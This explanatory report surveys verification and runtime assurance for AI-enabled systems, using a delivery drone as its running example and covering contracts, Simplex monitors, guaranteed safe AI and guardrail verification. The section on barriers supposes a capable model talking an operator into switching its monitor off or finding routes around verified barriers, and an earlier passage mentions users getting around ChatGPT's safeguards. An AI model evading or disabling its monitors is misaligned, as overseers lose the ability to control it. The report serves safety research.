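Suppose the drone must never descend while a person is within 3 metres of it horizontally. A vision-language model lists the people in each image. A program copies the list into a symbolic world model, which is a record of objects and their positions that other programs can apply logical rules to.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Daylight and a clean lens | A sharp image of the ground within 20 metres of the landing point |
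| Perception model | A sharp image | A list of every person in the image, with positions correct to 0.5 metres |
| Symbolic world model | A complete list | The same people in map coordinates, never more than 0.2 seconds out of date |
| Planner | A complete and current map | An order to descend only if every listed person is at least 5 metres from the landing point |
| Autopilot and motors | Wind below 10 metres per second | A descent within 1 metre of the vertical line above the landing point |

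The contracts also need an assumption about the yard, namely that nobody in it moves faster than 2 metres per second. A person can then move at most 0.4 metres before the map catches up. While the drone descends, its distance from any person is at least

5 − 0.5 − 0.4 − 1 = 3.1 metres,

so the requirement holds. A child running at 5 metres per second could cover a whole metre in that time. The distance could then fall to 2.5 metres, even though every component had kept its contract.

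This method is called assume–guarantee reasoning. One team can prove each row of the table separately, and a further proof shows that each guarantee implies the next component's assumption. The drone's components form a loop, which complicates the proof. The camera gives a sharp image only if the autopilot flies smoothly, and the autopilot's orders depend on earlier images. To avoid a circular argument, engineers prove that the guarantees hold at the start and that the guarantees at each later step follow from those at earlier steps.

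The contracts must also fix what the exchanged data mean. In their follow-up paper to the Shonan seminar, Zheng and colleagues list what to specify: the object vocabulary, coordinate system, units, time of validity and uncertainty, along with a way to report "unknown". If the perception model outputs positions relative to the drone and the world model treats them as relative to the clinic, the data have the right format but people's locations in the world model are wrong.

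Engineers can also derive a component's contract from the guarantee they want for the whole system. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) models an aircraft's controller and motion without its perception network, then generates the assumptions the network has to satisfy. The network's developers then know which errors matter, but they still have to show that the network avoids them.

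### A person missing from the map

Suppose a man in a dark coat is crouching beside the landing point and the perception model fails to detect him. The world model's list of people is then empty. The planner's condition, that every listed person is at least 5 metres away, is true of an empty list, so the planner orders a descent and the autopilot carries it out accurately.

Every proof about the later components is still valid, because each has the form "if the map is complete, then …". The map was incomplete, so the proofs don't apply to this landing. A format check wouldn't have caught the error, since the model should return an empty list for an empty yard. Zheng and colleagues describe the same kind of error, in which a pedestrian is missing from a scene graph. They add two related errors, in which a program records an uncertain relation as a definite fact or converts a symbolic action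 into the wrong physical coordinates.

The perception contract is the weakest in the table, because it has no formal specification and the evidence for it must come from tests. Zheng and colleagues want interfaces to pass on uncertainty. For example, the perception model could mark a dark corner of the yard as unknown, and the planner could treat it as occupied. This would protect the man in the coat only if the model detected that its view of the corner was unclear.

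### From one image to a whole landing

Suppose tests support a contract in which perception fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 per step. With a step every 0.2 seconds, an approach and landing of just over three minutes takes 1,000 steps. The probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

1,000 × 1/10,000 = 10%.

This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent. If they are independent, and each step has exactly the permitted probability, the result is

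1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%,

so independence by itself hardly helps. Failures that come in clusters can actually lower this figure. If each one lasts for 20 images, because the man stays in shadow for four seconds, the same failure rate gives only about a 0.5% chance that a landing contains any failure. But those failures are much more dangerous than a single missed image.

Recovery makes a much larger difference, and its effect depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose the drone can always stop in time unless perception fails three times in a row. If failures are independent, the probability of three in a row during the landing is about 998 × (1/10,000)³, or one in a billion. Without independence, we know only that a landing contains 0.1 failures on average. A dangerous landing needs at least three failures, so at most 0.1/3, or 3.3%, of landings can be dangerous.

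The two answers differ by a factor of more than thirty million. Successive images show the same coat in the same light, so assuming independence is probably far too optimistic. Under the first bound, however, getting the risk per landing down to one in a million requires a failure probability of one in a billion per step, and testing for that takes the roughly three billion clean trials calculated earlier.

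### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, is a form of runtime assurance. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified fallback controller, and uses a monitor to decide which of them is in charge. At each check:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor computes every state the drone could reach by the next check if it took that action, allowing for wind and measurement error.
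3. The monitor tests whether the fallback controller could keep the drone safe from all of those states.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the fallback controller takes over.

The advanced controller can take over again once its actions pass the test with some margin.

The monitor must switch to the fallback controller while recovery is still possible. Suppose the drone is flying towards the school's no-fly zone at its top speed of 15 metres per second. The fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every half second, the drone can travel another 7.5 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore switch if the drone is less than 30 metres from the zone. If it switched at 10 metres, the drone would enter the zone at about 11 metres per second despite braking fully.

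Let *R* be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the drone inside the safe set *S*. If the drone is in *R*, an action that passes the test keeps it there, and so does the fallback controller. A drone that starts in *R* therefore never leaves it. The proof must also cover the moments between checks, but it doesn't have to cover the advanced controller, which could be a language model of any size.

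Shielding is a milder intervention that changes an unsafe action instead of replacing the controller. When the drone gets too close to the zone for its speed, a shield could cut the speed to the highest value that passes the test. At 5 metres per second, the drone needs 2.5 metres to stop and covers 2.5 metres between checks, so it can fly as close as 5 metres to the zone. Zheng and colleagues suggest using a shield for individual unsafe actions and a switch for more serious problems, such as a broken contract assumption.

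### When the fallback does not help

Some situations have no safe fallback. A drone over a lake with a nearly empty battery can neither hover for long nor land, and a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may cause a crash. The monitor has to act well before such a situation arises, for example by preventing the drone from crossing the lake unless it has enough charge to return. If the designers can't find any states from which the fallback controller is always safe, the set *R* is empty and the proof fails.

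Faulty sensing is a harder problem. Simplex suits the no-fly zone because the monitor needs only a map and the drone's position. To protect the man in the dark coat, the monitor must detect him. If the planner's world model wrongly shows an empty yard, a monitor that uses the same model will miss him too. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop held in Philadelphia for the US National Science Foundation, identifies the lack of ground truth at run time as the main limit on monitoring. A separate sensor, such as a downward-facing radar, would help, but the team would then need evidence that the two sensors rarely fail together.

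Monitors can also intervene too often. If the clinic is 25 metres from the school, a monitor that assumes top speed and always switches within 30 metres of the zone will never let the drone arrive. False alarms also add up, as failures do. With two checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would interrupt the flight about every eight minutes. Engineers often set such thresholds by testing, which Zheng and colleagues stress provides empirical evidence and not a formal guarantee.

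### Two vehicles with cameras

Researchers have analyzed small vision systems in closed loop, where a network's outputs affect its later inputs. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) studies a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Every 0.05 seconds, a network sets the braking force based on a camera image.

Cai and colleagues replaced the camera with an image generator, a second network trained to draw the scene at a given distance, because nobody can list all the images a real camera might produce. Four extra inputs, each between −0.01 and 0.01, vary the picture. Joining the generator, the braking network and the equations of motion gives one large network that takes a distance and a speed and returns the next distance and speed. Ordinary verifiers can analyse this network, and Cai and colleagues used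 α,β-CROWN.

The analysis divides distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells, and computes which cells the car could reach next from each one. Rounding to whole cells causes large errors. A car 60 metres away moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.5 centimetres in a step. That may be enough to touch the next cell, which is 60 centimetres wide, and the analysis must then allow for the car being anywhere in it. After about a hundred steps, an almost stationary car appears to reach the obstacle.

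With this one-step method, the verifier could not prove any cell safe for the convolutional version of the network. Cai and colleagues then chained two or three steps into a larger network so that rounding happened less often.

| Braking network | Steps per second | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe with 1, 2 and 3 steps chained | Undecided after 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 20 | 3,463 cells | 0, 384 and 2,669 cells | 38.7% |
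| Transformer | 20 | 3,517 cells | 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells | 7.8% |

Many of the unsafe cells are presumably ones from which no brakes could stop the car, such as 1 metre away at 30 metres per second. Slowing the convolutional controller to five decisions a second made it slightly worse but much easier to verify. The number of cells found unsafe rose by 4.4%, while the undecided share fell to 3.5%.

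These proofs are about a complete loop, and the transformer version shows that such proofs are possible for a network with attention. But that network has only two attention layers, and the proofs cover only images the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator doesn't guarantee safety in the real world. *Closing the Loop* (2026) evaluates a newer verifier, CLIPPER, on the same braking system, including the generator.

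Cai and colleagues also analysed an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, again replacing the camera with an image generator. They proved that if the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, it converges to a small region near the centre. When they chained two steps, this region covered 240 of 16,384 cells, compared with 661 for the older method.

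In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues took a statistical approach to a similar aircraft system, an experimental one from Boeing. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images, counted how often it confused one position with another, and replaced the camera and network with a table of these error rates. A model checker then computed the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn more than 35 degrees. The size of the table doesn't depend on the size of the network, so the method could also work with a foundation model.

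The system also checks at run time for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. When it finds one, it takes another image, and after a set number of failed attempts, it aborts. About 82% of the images passed this check.

The published error rates are high enough that a reader can check part of the result by hand. An aircraft that is exactly on course gets an order to turn 39% of the time. The probability that it has turned too far by the second decision is 0.98% without the guard and 0.43% with it. In this coarse model of the aircraft, any second turn in the same direction counts as turning too far, so comparing the two probabilities is more informative than either one alone.

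Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that conditions don't change and that every image is an independent sample. If the system may take ten images before it aborts, and each has a 17.9% chance of failing the check, the chance of an abort is about 3 in 100 million. But a smeared lens could make all ten images fail. The error rates are also estimates. The researchers computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but within two hours their tool couldn't finish the computation for horizons longer than four steps.

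### Adding a foundation model

In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose using a vision-language model as the monitor. Their example is an experimental NASA rover that must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. A language model helps translate this requirement into temporal logic, and a person chooses between the possible meanings. The monitor then uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, to check in each image whether the rover is on the path and whether it has reached the cone. A score above 0.4 counts as "yes". In the example, the monitor reports success from the third image onwards.

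This is a research idea with one worked example, and it doesn't prove anything about the rover's behaviour. The monitor depends on CLIP just as the planner depends on the perception model, so a wrong CLIP score produces a false symbol. The requirement is also hard to enforce without a deadline. A monitor can confirm that the rover has reached the cone, but while the rover is still moving, it can't establish that the rover never will.

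At the Shonan seminar, Xi Zheng presented a system closer to the drone. According to the seminar's report by Zheng and colleagues, it assesses landing sites by building a symbolic world model from a drone's images. A language model drafts the safety rules, people review them, and a logic engine applies them to each possible site. In experiments, the system was safer than purely neural methods. These results support using explicit symbols, but they do not prove that the system is safe. The logic engine would still approve a site if the images had not revealed a person there.

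The follow-up paper puts these ideas together in the Foundation Model Assurance Stack, which is a proposal and not a system that anyone has built and tested as a whole. It has three pillars and a runtime layer:

| Part | What it contributes | In the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models as assistants | World models, draft specifications and plans, but no direct control | The list of people in the yard |
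| Testing | Failure modes and thresholds | The light level at which the model starts to miss people |
| Verification | Proved properties, monitors and safety limits | The proof of the 3-metre distance |
| Runtime layer | A Simplex arrangement that uses the results of the other three | A switch to hovering when the light is too poor |

The stack's main attraction is that its parts use the same symbols, so a failure found in testing can lead directly to a new condition in the monitor. Many of its ingredients exist separately, including Simplex, neural network verifiers and tools that turn traffic rules into tests. The missing person exposes its least developed part. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still lack theories of how uncertainty passes from one component to the next and of which properties survive the conversion from images to symbols. Researchers also disagree about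 whether symbolic world models are the right foundation.

### Updates and certification

Contracts are supposed to reduce the work of updating a component. If a new perception model satisfies the old contract, the proofs about the planner and autopilot still apply. But the team has to collect new evidence that the model satisfies the contract. For a failure limit of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The team also has to check the model's speed as well as its accuracy. Suppose the new model finds people more reliably but is slower, so the map can be 0.4 seconds out of date. A person can move 0.8 metres in that time, so the guaranteed distance falls to 2.7 metres and the drone no longer meets its requirement.

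A Simplex proof remains valid after any change to the advanced controller, provided that the monitor doesn't use the updated model. This is a strong practical argument for the architecture, because suppliers of foundation models often release new versions.

Certification authorities have traditionally approved a fixed design. As a research goal, Zheng and colleagues propose a continuous assurance case, which links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. After an update or a change in conditions, engineers could then see which claims are affected.

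According to Mavridou and colleagues in November 2025, the software standard DO-178 remains the mandatory baseline for all safety-critical aviation software that doesn't use AI. It was not designed for neural networks, and the G-34 working group at the standards body SAE is preparing AI guidance to complement it. *Science of Safe AI* lists a joint European and American taxonomy of AI terms among its documents for aviation, which suggests that this work is still at an early stage.

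Mitra Nasri of Eindhoven University of Technology discussed two standards for cars at the Shonan seminar. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning components, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a working perception model misses a pedestrian. Nasri recommended scenario-based testing, measures to reduce risk and a structured safety argument, and named ambiguous requirements, large input spaces and rare cases as the main difficulties. *Science of Safe AI* also lists UL 4600, a standard for autonomous driving. The seminar's participants concluded in March 2026 that existing standards were still immature for AI components.

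A team that wants approval for the drone therefore has good reason to keep the drone's monitor and fallback controller free of AI, so that it can certify them as conventional software. This is feasible for the no-fly zone, where a position and a map are enough. It is much harder for people in the yard, because detecting them reliably may require a trained network.

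## Should the model itself be verified at all?

A drone's operators can keep it out of a school's no-fly zone without proving anything about its language model, but protecting people in a clinic's yard still depends on a trained network. Researchers therefore disagree about how much effort to spend verifying models directly and how much a system can guarantee without it. Some doubt that any proof gives strong guarantees about the physical world.

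### A real language model as the target

Taylor Johnson called his talk at the Shonan seminar "Let's Verify ChatGPT". According to the summary by Zheng and colleagues in the seminar's report, he thought it more realistic than verifying ChatGPT to target small models whose developers publish everything, such as Hugging Face's SmolLM2-135M (135 million parameters) or Ai2's OLMo2 1B (one billion). With published weights, every team can work on the same network.

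Johnson argued that a shared target would change what researchers work on, though he did not claim that a proof was close. Most verification work has been on image classifiers, and targeting a language model would require researchers to develop specifications for text and methods for transformers. He suggested starting with sentiment analysis, hate-speech detection and guardrail models, which are small classifiers that screen a larger model's inputs or outputs. He also noted that companies are building smaller, more specialised models, which brings realistic targets closer to what verifiers can handle.

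Verifying SmolLM2 is further off than its parameter count suggests. It is slightly smaller than VGG16, but about 1,800 times the size of the vision transformers that the 2026 competition's best tool had so much trouble verifying. Those transformers also only classify, whereas SmolLM2 writes text.

The best reason to try to verify the model anyway is that many safety barriers are themselves trained networks. When a team puts a guardrail model in front of a language model, part of the system's safety depends on that smaller network, and if nobody can verify it either, the team can only test it. Progress on verifying small transformers would therefore help even if nobody ever verified a chatbot.

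### Securing the system first

In their follow-up paper, Zheng and colleagues argue that deploying a system should not require directly verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model if the system's safety can be established in other ways. They would ask how far researchers can extend the boundary within which they can specify, check and enforce correctness, rather than how large a model they can verify.

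One argument against verifying the model itself is that a proved property of a model has practical value only if someone connects it to a requirement of the system. Suppose a verifier proves that the drone's command stays the same when the embedding of one word moves by a small distance. The operators need the parcel to reach the right clinic, and the proof doesn't show that it will. A proof that the autopilot rejects every route through the no-fly zone would show that the system meets one of their requirements.

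Johnson is one of the paper's authors, so the two positions are compatible. The paper keeps direct verification as a later goal and accepts that verifying neural components can be worthwhile. The positions differ mainly in emphasis. Johnson wants researchers to pursue an ambitious target now because of what they would learn, while the paper gives priority to the guarantees that a deployed system needs.

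The argument depends on being able to establish safety in other ways. This is often possible for a drone, which can brake or hover, but it is much less clear for an assistant that writes letters to a company's customers. A misleading letter must be detected before it can be held back, and nobody has a formal specification of "misleading". Zheng and colleagues wrote about software-controlled machines, so their argument may not extend to such assistants.

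### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the more ambitious proposal that developers of dangerous systems provide a quantitative safety guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants have to. It argues that testing is insufficient because testers can miss serious failures, especially ones that other people are trying to find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.

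The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof or a bound showing how well the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. If *W* is the world model, φ the specification and ε the tolerated risk, the verifier has to establish that

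P(the system violates φ, according to *W*) ≤ ε.

A proof that violations are impossible is the special case ε = 0. Society should ideally choose the acceptable risk through collective deliberation.

The framework doesn't require verifying the AI model's weights. The verifier may check the system's outputs instead, even if the AI can't be interpreted. In that respect, guaranteed safe AI is closer to the system-level approach than to Johnson's challenge. It differs from the system-level approach in scope, since some of its examples concern household robots, medical advice and the climate.

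Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part on its own scale:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges evaluate the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
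| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logical rules in which neural networks interpret some of the terms | An automated search for failures, based on outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the claim holds in every possible world | Rules that AI assembles from parts that people have audited | The same search, also using internal states |
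| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The levels rank approaches by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded, without accounting for how likely it is to succeed. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above.

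A high level on one scale doesn't compensate for a low level on another. Cai and colleagues proved properties of a braking car using a sound verifier (level 9) and a precise hand-written specification. But they modeled the camera with a trained image generator, and that part of the world model is level 1.

Different claims about the drone also need different levels of modelling. "No command contains an altitude above 100 metres" concerns only the command text, so it needs no world model. "The drone never enters the no-fly zone" needs a model of the drone's motion and the wind, which experts could audit. "The drone never harms anyone" needs a definition of harm and a model of how people behave, and nobody has either in a form a verifier could use.

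### Putting doubt into the model

Nobody knows exactly how the world works, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent its own uncertainty. One method keeps several theories *T* and weights each by its probability given the data *D*. The overall risk is then

P(harm) = Σ P(*T*|*D*) × P(harm|*T*).

Suppose one theory of the wind around the clinic has a probability of 99% and implies one accident in a million flights. A second theory, with sudden gusts, has a probability of 1% and implies one accident in a hundred flights. The overall risk is about one in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the unlikely theory. The calculation fails if the true theory isn't among those considered, because a missing theory adds nothing to the total. Computing the theories' probabilities exactly is also usually infeasible, so the proposal relies on approximations that improve with more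 computation.

Another method allows for a whole set of human actions instead of predicting one. The earlier calculation for the clinic's yard assumed only that people move no faster than 2 metres per second, so it didn't matter why or in which direction they moved. But someone still has to choose the limit, and a higher limit rules out more landings.

The risk of an error in the world model also accumulates over time, as the risk of a perception failure does over a landing. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any second, given that it has been right so far, a proved property is guaranteed to still hold with a probability of about 92% after a day, but only about 7% after 30 days. The drone might well be safe for the whole month, but the guarantee would be too weak to show it.

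### Objections from the physical world

Sceptics of guaranteed safe AI point out that a proof applies to symbols rather than to physical systems. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, NASA engineers used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal errors. The check didn't cover the parachute, the terrain or a defective transistor. No one has proved that a drone or self-driving car won't crash, even though such a proof would be worth a lot of money. The sceptics conclude that engineers can get estimates about physical systems but not guarantees, and that calling an estimate a guarantee encourages false confidence.

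The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a bound on risk above zero and states it relative to a world model, so objections to promising zero risk do not apply to it. A weaker form of the objection still applies if experts estimated the probabilities in the world model, because the bound can be no more reliable than their estimates, however rigorous the proof is.

The next objection is that the most serious threats are too complex to model. One proposed application is a machine that makes DNA but refuses dangerous sequences. Predicting from a sequence alone whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating the virus in a human body. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simplified cell.

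Defenders reply that nobody needs to simulate a body. Dalrymple and colleagues list synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier applications, and a machine can compare an order with a list of known sequences. This reply works for listed sequences, but Dalrymple and colleagues also give the example of a system that keeps a sequence's risk of harmful applications below a set bound. That system would have to account for pathogens that nobody has listed, so the sceptics' objection holds for this broader part of the proposal.

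Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present state of the world. Scientists at Google who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so we are far from having a detailed starting point for predicting a person's behaviour. Defenders answer that a proof can cover a range of starting points, just as the drone's proof covers every wind below a limit. This works when one action is safe across the whole range, but not when the range is so wide that every action, including doing nothing, could cause harm.

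Sceptics also doubt that AI will remove these obstacles in time. They accept that it will help with proofs but expect it to help much less with modelling, because experts have already worked on modelling for decades and an AI system that only matched them would not necessarily supply the missing science. Some defenders agree that modelling is the hardest problem and conclude that researchers should design provably safe infrastructure now, so that the designs are ready when the tools are available. Developments since 2024 support the sceptics' distinction between proofs and modelling. AI agents have become very good at proving theorems about short programs that come with expert specifications, but there is no comparable evidence that they can write accurate models of people or ecosystems.

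The last objection, a practical one, is that a customer can't easily tell whether the machine they are using is the one described in the proof, even though anyone can recheck the proof itself. The machine's circuits could contain a defect or a hidden change, and a chatbot runs on a computer the customer never sees. Sceptics conclude that such guarantees would need continuous physical inspections. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that an altered device could no longer identify itself as the original. In *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan from May 2026, Ammann also treats this as an open problem. She points to methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party check a claim without seeing the confidential details behind it, but acknowledges that adapting them will take further work.

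### ARIA's programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has funded work on these ideas through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme due to run from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

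The plan included an £18 million grant for one non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, and expected the winner to work from early 2026 until the end of the programme. ARIA cancelled the grant in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have selected none of the applicants. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would soon be available anyway.

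ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. The theory projects include work on probabilistic programs at the University of Kent. Through a separate £3.4 million call, ARIA funded six teams to research social questions, such as who should decide which risks are acceptable.

A second change matters more for the dispute about the physical world. ARIA dropped a further round of funding it had planned for applications that combine software and physical processes, such as energy networks and clinical trials, and gave priority to cybersecurity. It said AI had advanced faster than it had projected, which disproved its hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, adds that early international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. She still hopes to extend the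 work to physical systems as the tools mature.

The new priority is sensible because software has exact semantics and AI is making cyberattacks easier. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the connections that power grids and water systems rely on. Under the call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams work in eight-week cycles to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate group attacks each result. By late 2026, ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its earlier cybersecurity call.

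The results that ARIA describes so far are mostly preparatory. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for AI. This work is useful, but it did not produce an AI system operating under a proved guarantee. The programme has therefore not yet tested the claim that its founder and the sceptics disagree about, and its move towards cybersecurity makes a test before 2028 less likely.

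### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the most worrying AI systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too, because those systems would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But being able to predict the results of one's own plan doesn't imply being able to bound the results of every plan. A burglar needs to know only one way into a building and can change plans on arrival, while a guard who promises that nobody can get in has to know every way in.

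They also argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and useful, since people can question a stated assumption, such as a limit of 2 metres per second. Explicit assumptions make the resulting guarantee open to inspection but do not necessarily make it strong.

Predictions that operators publish before deployment would provide better evidence. Suppose they use a world model that has never been fitted to data from a particular town to prove that the drone will leave its planned corridor there on at most one flight in 10,000. About 30,000 flights in that town without an excursion would support the bound with 95% confidence. The town needs to be new because a bound that holds only where engineers have already tested the drone adds little to those tests. Similar results in several towns, in bad weather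 and after building work, should persuade a reasonable sceptic that world models can be accurate enough for this kind of task. If excursions kept coming from causes that the model had left out, a defender of world models should conclude that the main difficulty is listing the causes.

### Are barriers enough for a capable model?

A barrier restricts a model only in the ways its designers thought of. The drone's monitor can reject any unsafe command, but it can't stop a model from persuading an operator to switch the monitor off. A more capable model would probably be better at finding ways around a barrier.

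Verified barriers have a mixed record. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, one of them a helicopter that carries people. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

Zheng and colleagues' position would be much stronger if capable AI agents, given plenty of time and an incentive to succeed, repeatedly failed to get past verified barriers while still completing useful work behind them. If the agents kept getting past the barriers through routes that the threat model omitted, supporters of the system-level approach should limit it to models too weak to find those routes. That wouldn't automatically favour verifying the model, because nobody knows how to specify "never manipulates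 an operator" as a property of weights. It might be safer to keep a model that can find such routes out of the system.

### Do narrow results extend to broad ones?

Johnson's challenge and guaranteed safe AI both depend on success with small problems helping with larger ones. Johnson hopes that work on small language models will lead to methods for realistic ones, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope that simple provable devices will become parts of larger provable systems. Sceptics expect the early successes to come from problems that someone could already specify, and progress to stop at problems that no one knows how to specify.

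A team could verify the same useful property on a series of transformers, each ten times as large as the last. If the time per proof rose roughly in proportion to model size, doubters should take Johnson's target much more seriously. If it rose by a factor of a thousand each time, he and his supporters should expect to need a different kind of model or proof. Success on a single model would be weak evidence, because the team might have chosen one that was easy to verify.

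The harder test for guaranteed safe AI is whether its specifications generalise. Researchers could build a DNA screening system without giving it any information about some known pathogens, state a bound on how often it would approve a dangerous order, and then submit orders for sequences from those pathogens. If the bound held, that would be evidence that the method works on pathogens the system wasn't given. If the system recognised only close relatives of the sequences it had been given, defenders of the approach should claim only that it reliably detects what is on its list.

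Ammann's plan starts with cybersecurity and aims for physical systems later. Verified firewalls would show that AI can greatly reduce the effort of producing proofs, which would be a substantial result. But they would provide little evidence about household robots or medical advice, because a firewall's rules concern data that a program can read exactly. ARIA gave speed and urgency as its reasons for the change, so the change isn't evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

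## Which intermediate milestones are plausible, and how would one know they were reached?

According to the Shonan seminar's report by Zheng and colleagues, participants proposed approaching their distant goals in stages. Researchers would start with tasks such as checking syntax, verifying guardrail models, translating code with certificates and writing specifications for domains that already have a formal structure. They would then move on to verified planners and scientific foundation models, and eventually to complete systems in constrained domains.

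The follow-up paper by Zheng and colleagues describes four stages. The first covers tasks whose answers an independent program can check. The second combines such results into claims about whole systems, and the third keeps a machine within proved limits while it operates. Researchers turn to verifying foundation models directly only in the fourth stage.

Both documents order the work by how easily someone can check a result, not by model size. A huge model that translates code with certificates can therefore come before a small one that plans a drone's route. Neither document gives dates or a numerical test for completing a stage, so the pass criteria below are this report's suggestions. Their exact thresholds are debatable, but a team should set them before it starts, and outsiders should be able to tell if it has failed.

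### A guardrail model, including its text encoder

The participants chose guardrail models as an early target because they are small and critical to safety. A guardrail meets the specification if it flags every harmful message in a stated set. The safeNLP proofs don't establish this, because they leave out the encoder that turns text into numbers.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained guardrails based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and tried to prove that they flag toxic messages. In each guardrail, a transformer turns the message into a vector *x*, and a last step called the classification head computes the score σ(*w*·*x* + *b*), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. The guardrail flags the message if the score is above a threshold.

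One calculation can verify such a head over a whole box of vectors. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, *b* is 0, the first coordinate lies between 1 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1. The lowest possible sum is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, so every vector in the box scores at least σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the vectors of 10,000 messages known to be toxic. Every configuration failed for all three guardrails. But some of the messages had scores as low as 0.002 to 0.07, below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. A box around all the messages can't pass if the guardrail misses one of them, and running the guardrail on the messages would have revealed any misses.

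The boxes also fit large models badly. A single box built from 9,900 messages contained 83% of new toxic messages for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to how harmful content is spread across Llama's internal space, but the number of dimensions explains much of it. A new value has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates are independent, a new message has an 86% chance of lying inside the box in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and a 44% chance in Llama's 4,096.

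They also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the vectors and computed how much of each distribution the guardrail would flag: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. In an ordinary test on 100 toxic messages, the guardrails caught 85%, 100% and 86%. BERT's two figures are so far apart that the fitted distribution probably describes its vectors poorly. Lowering the threshold raised GPT-2's certified figure to 98%, but the guardrail then flagged 83 of 100 harmless messages.

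None of these results covers the encoder. *CluCERT* (2025) and similar work avoid analyzing the encoder by using randomized smoothing, which treats the whole model as a black box. *CluCERT* replaces random words with similar ones, runs the classifier on many variants and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the original classifier, and holds only with a stated confidence.

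*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) more directly bounds how much inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the classifier's margin. If the margin is 3 and one edit can change it by at most 1.2, no two edits can change the label. The paper presents this as a foundation that researchers could extend to more complex models. For transformers, they still need a useful bound on the effect of an edit that passes through the tokenizer and every attention layer.

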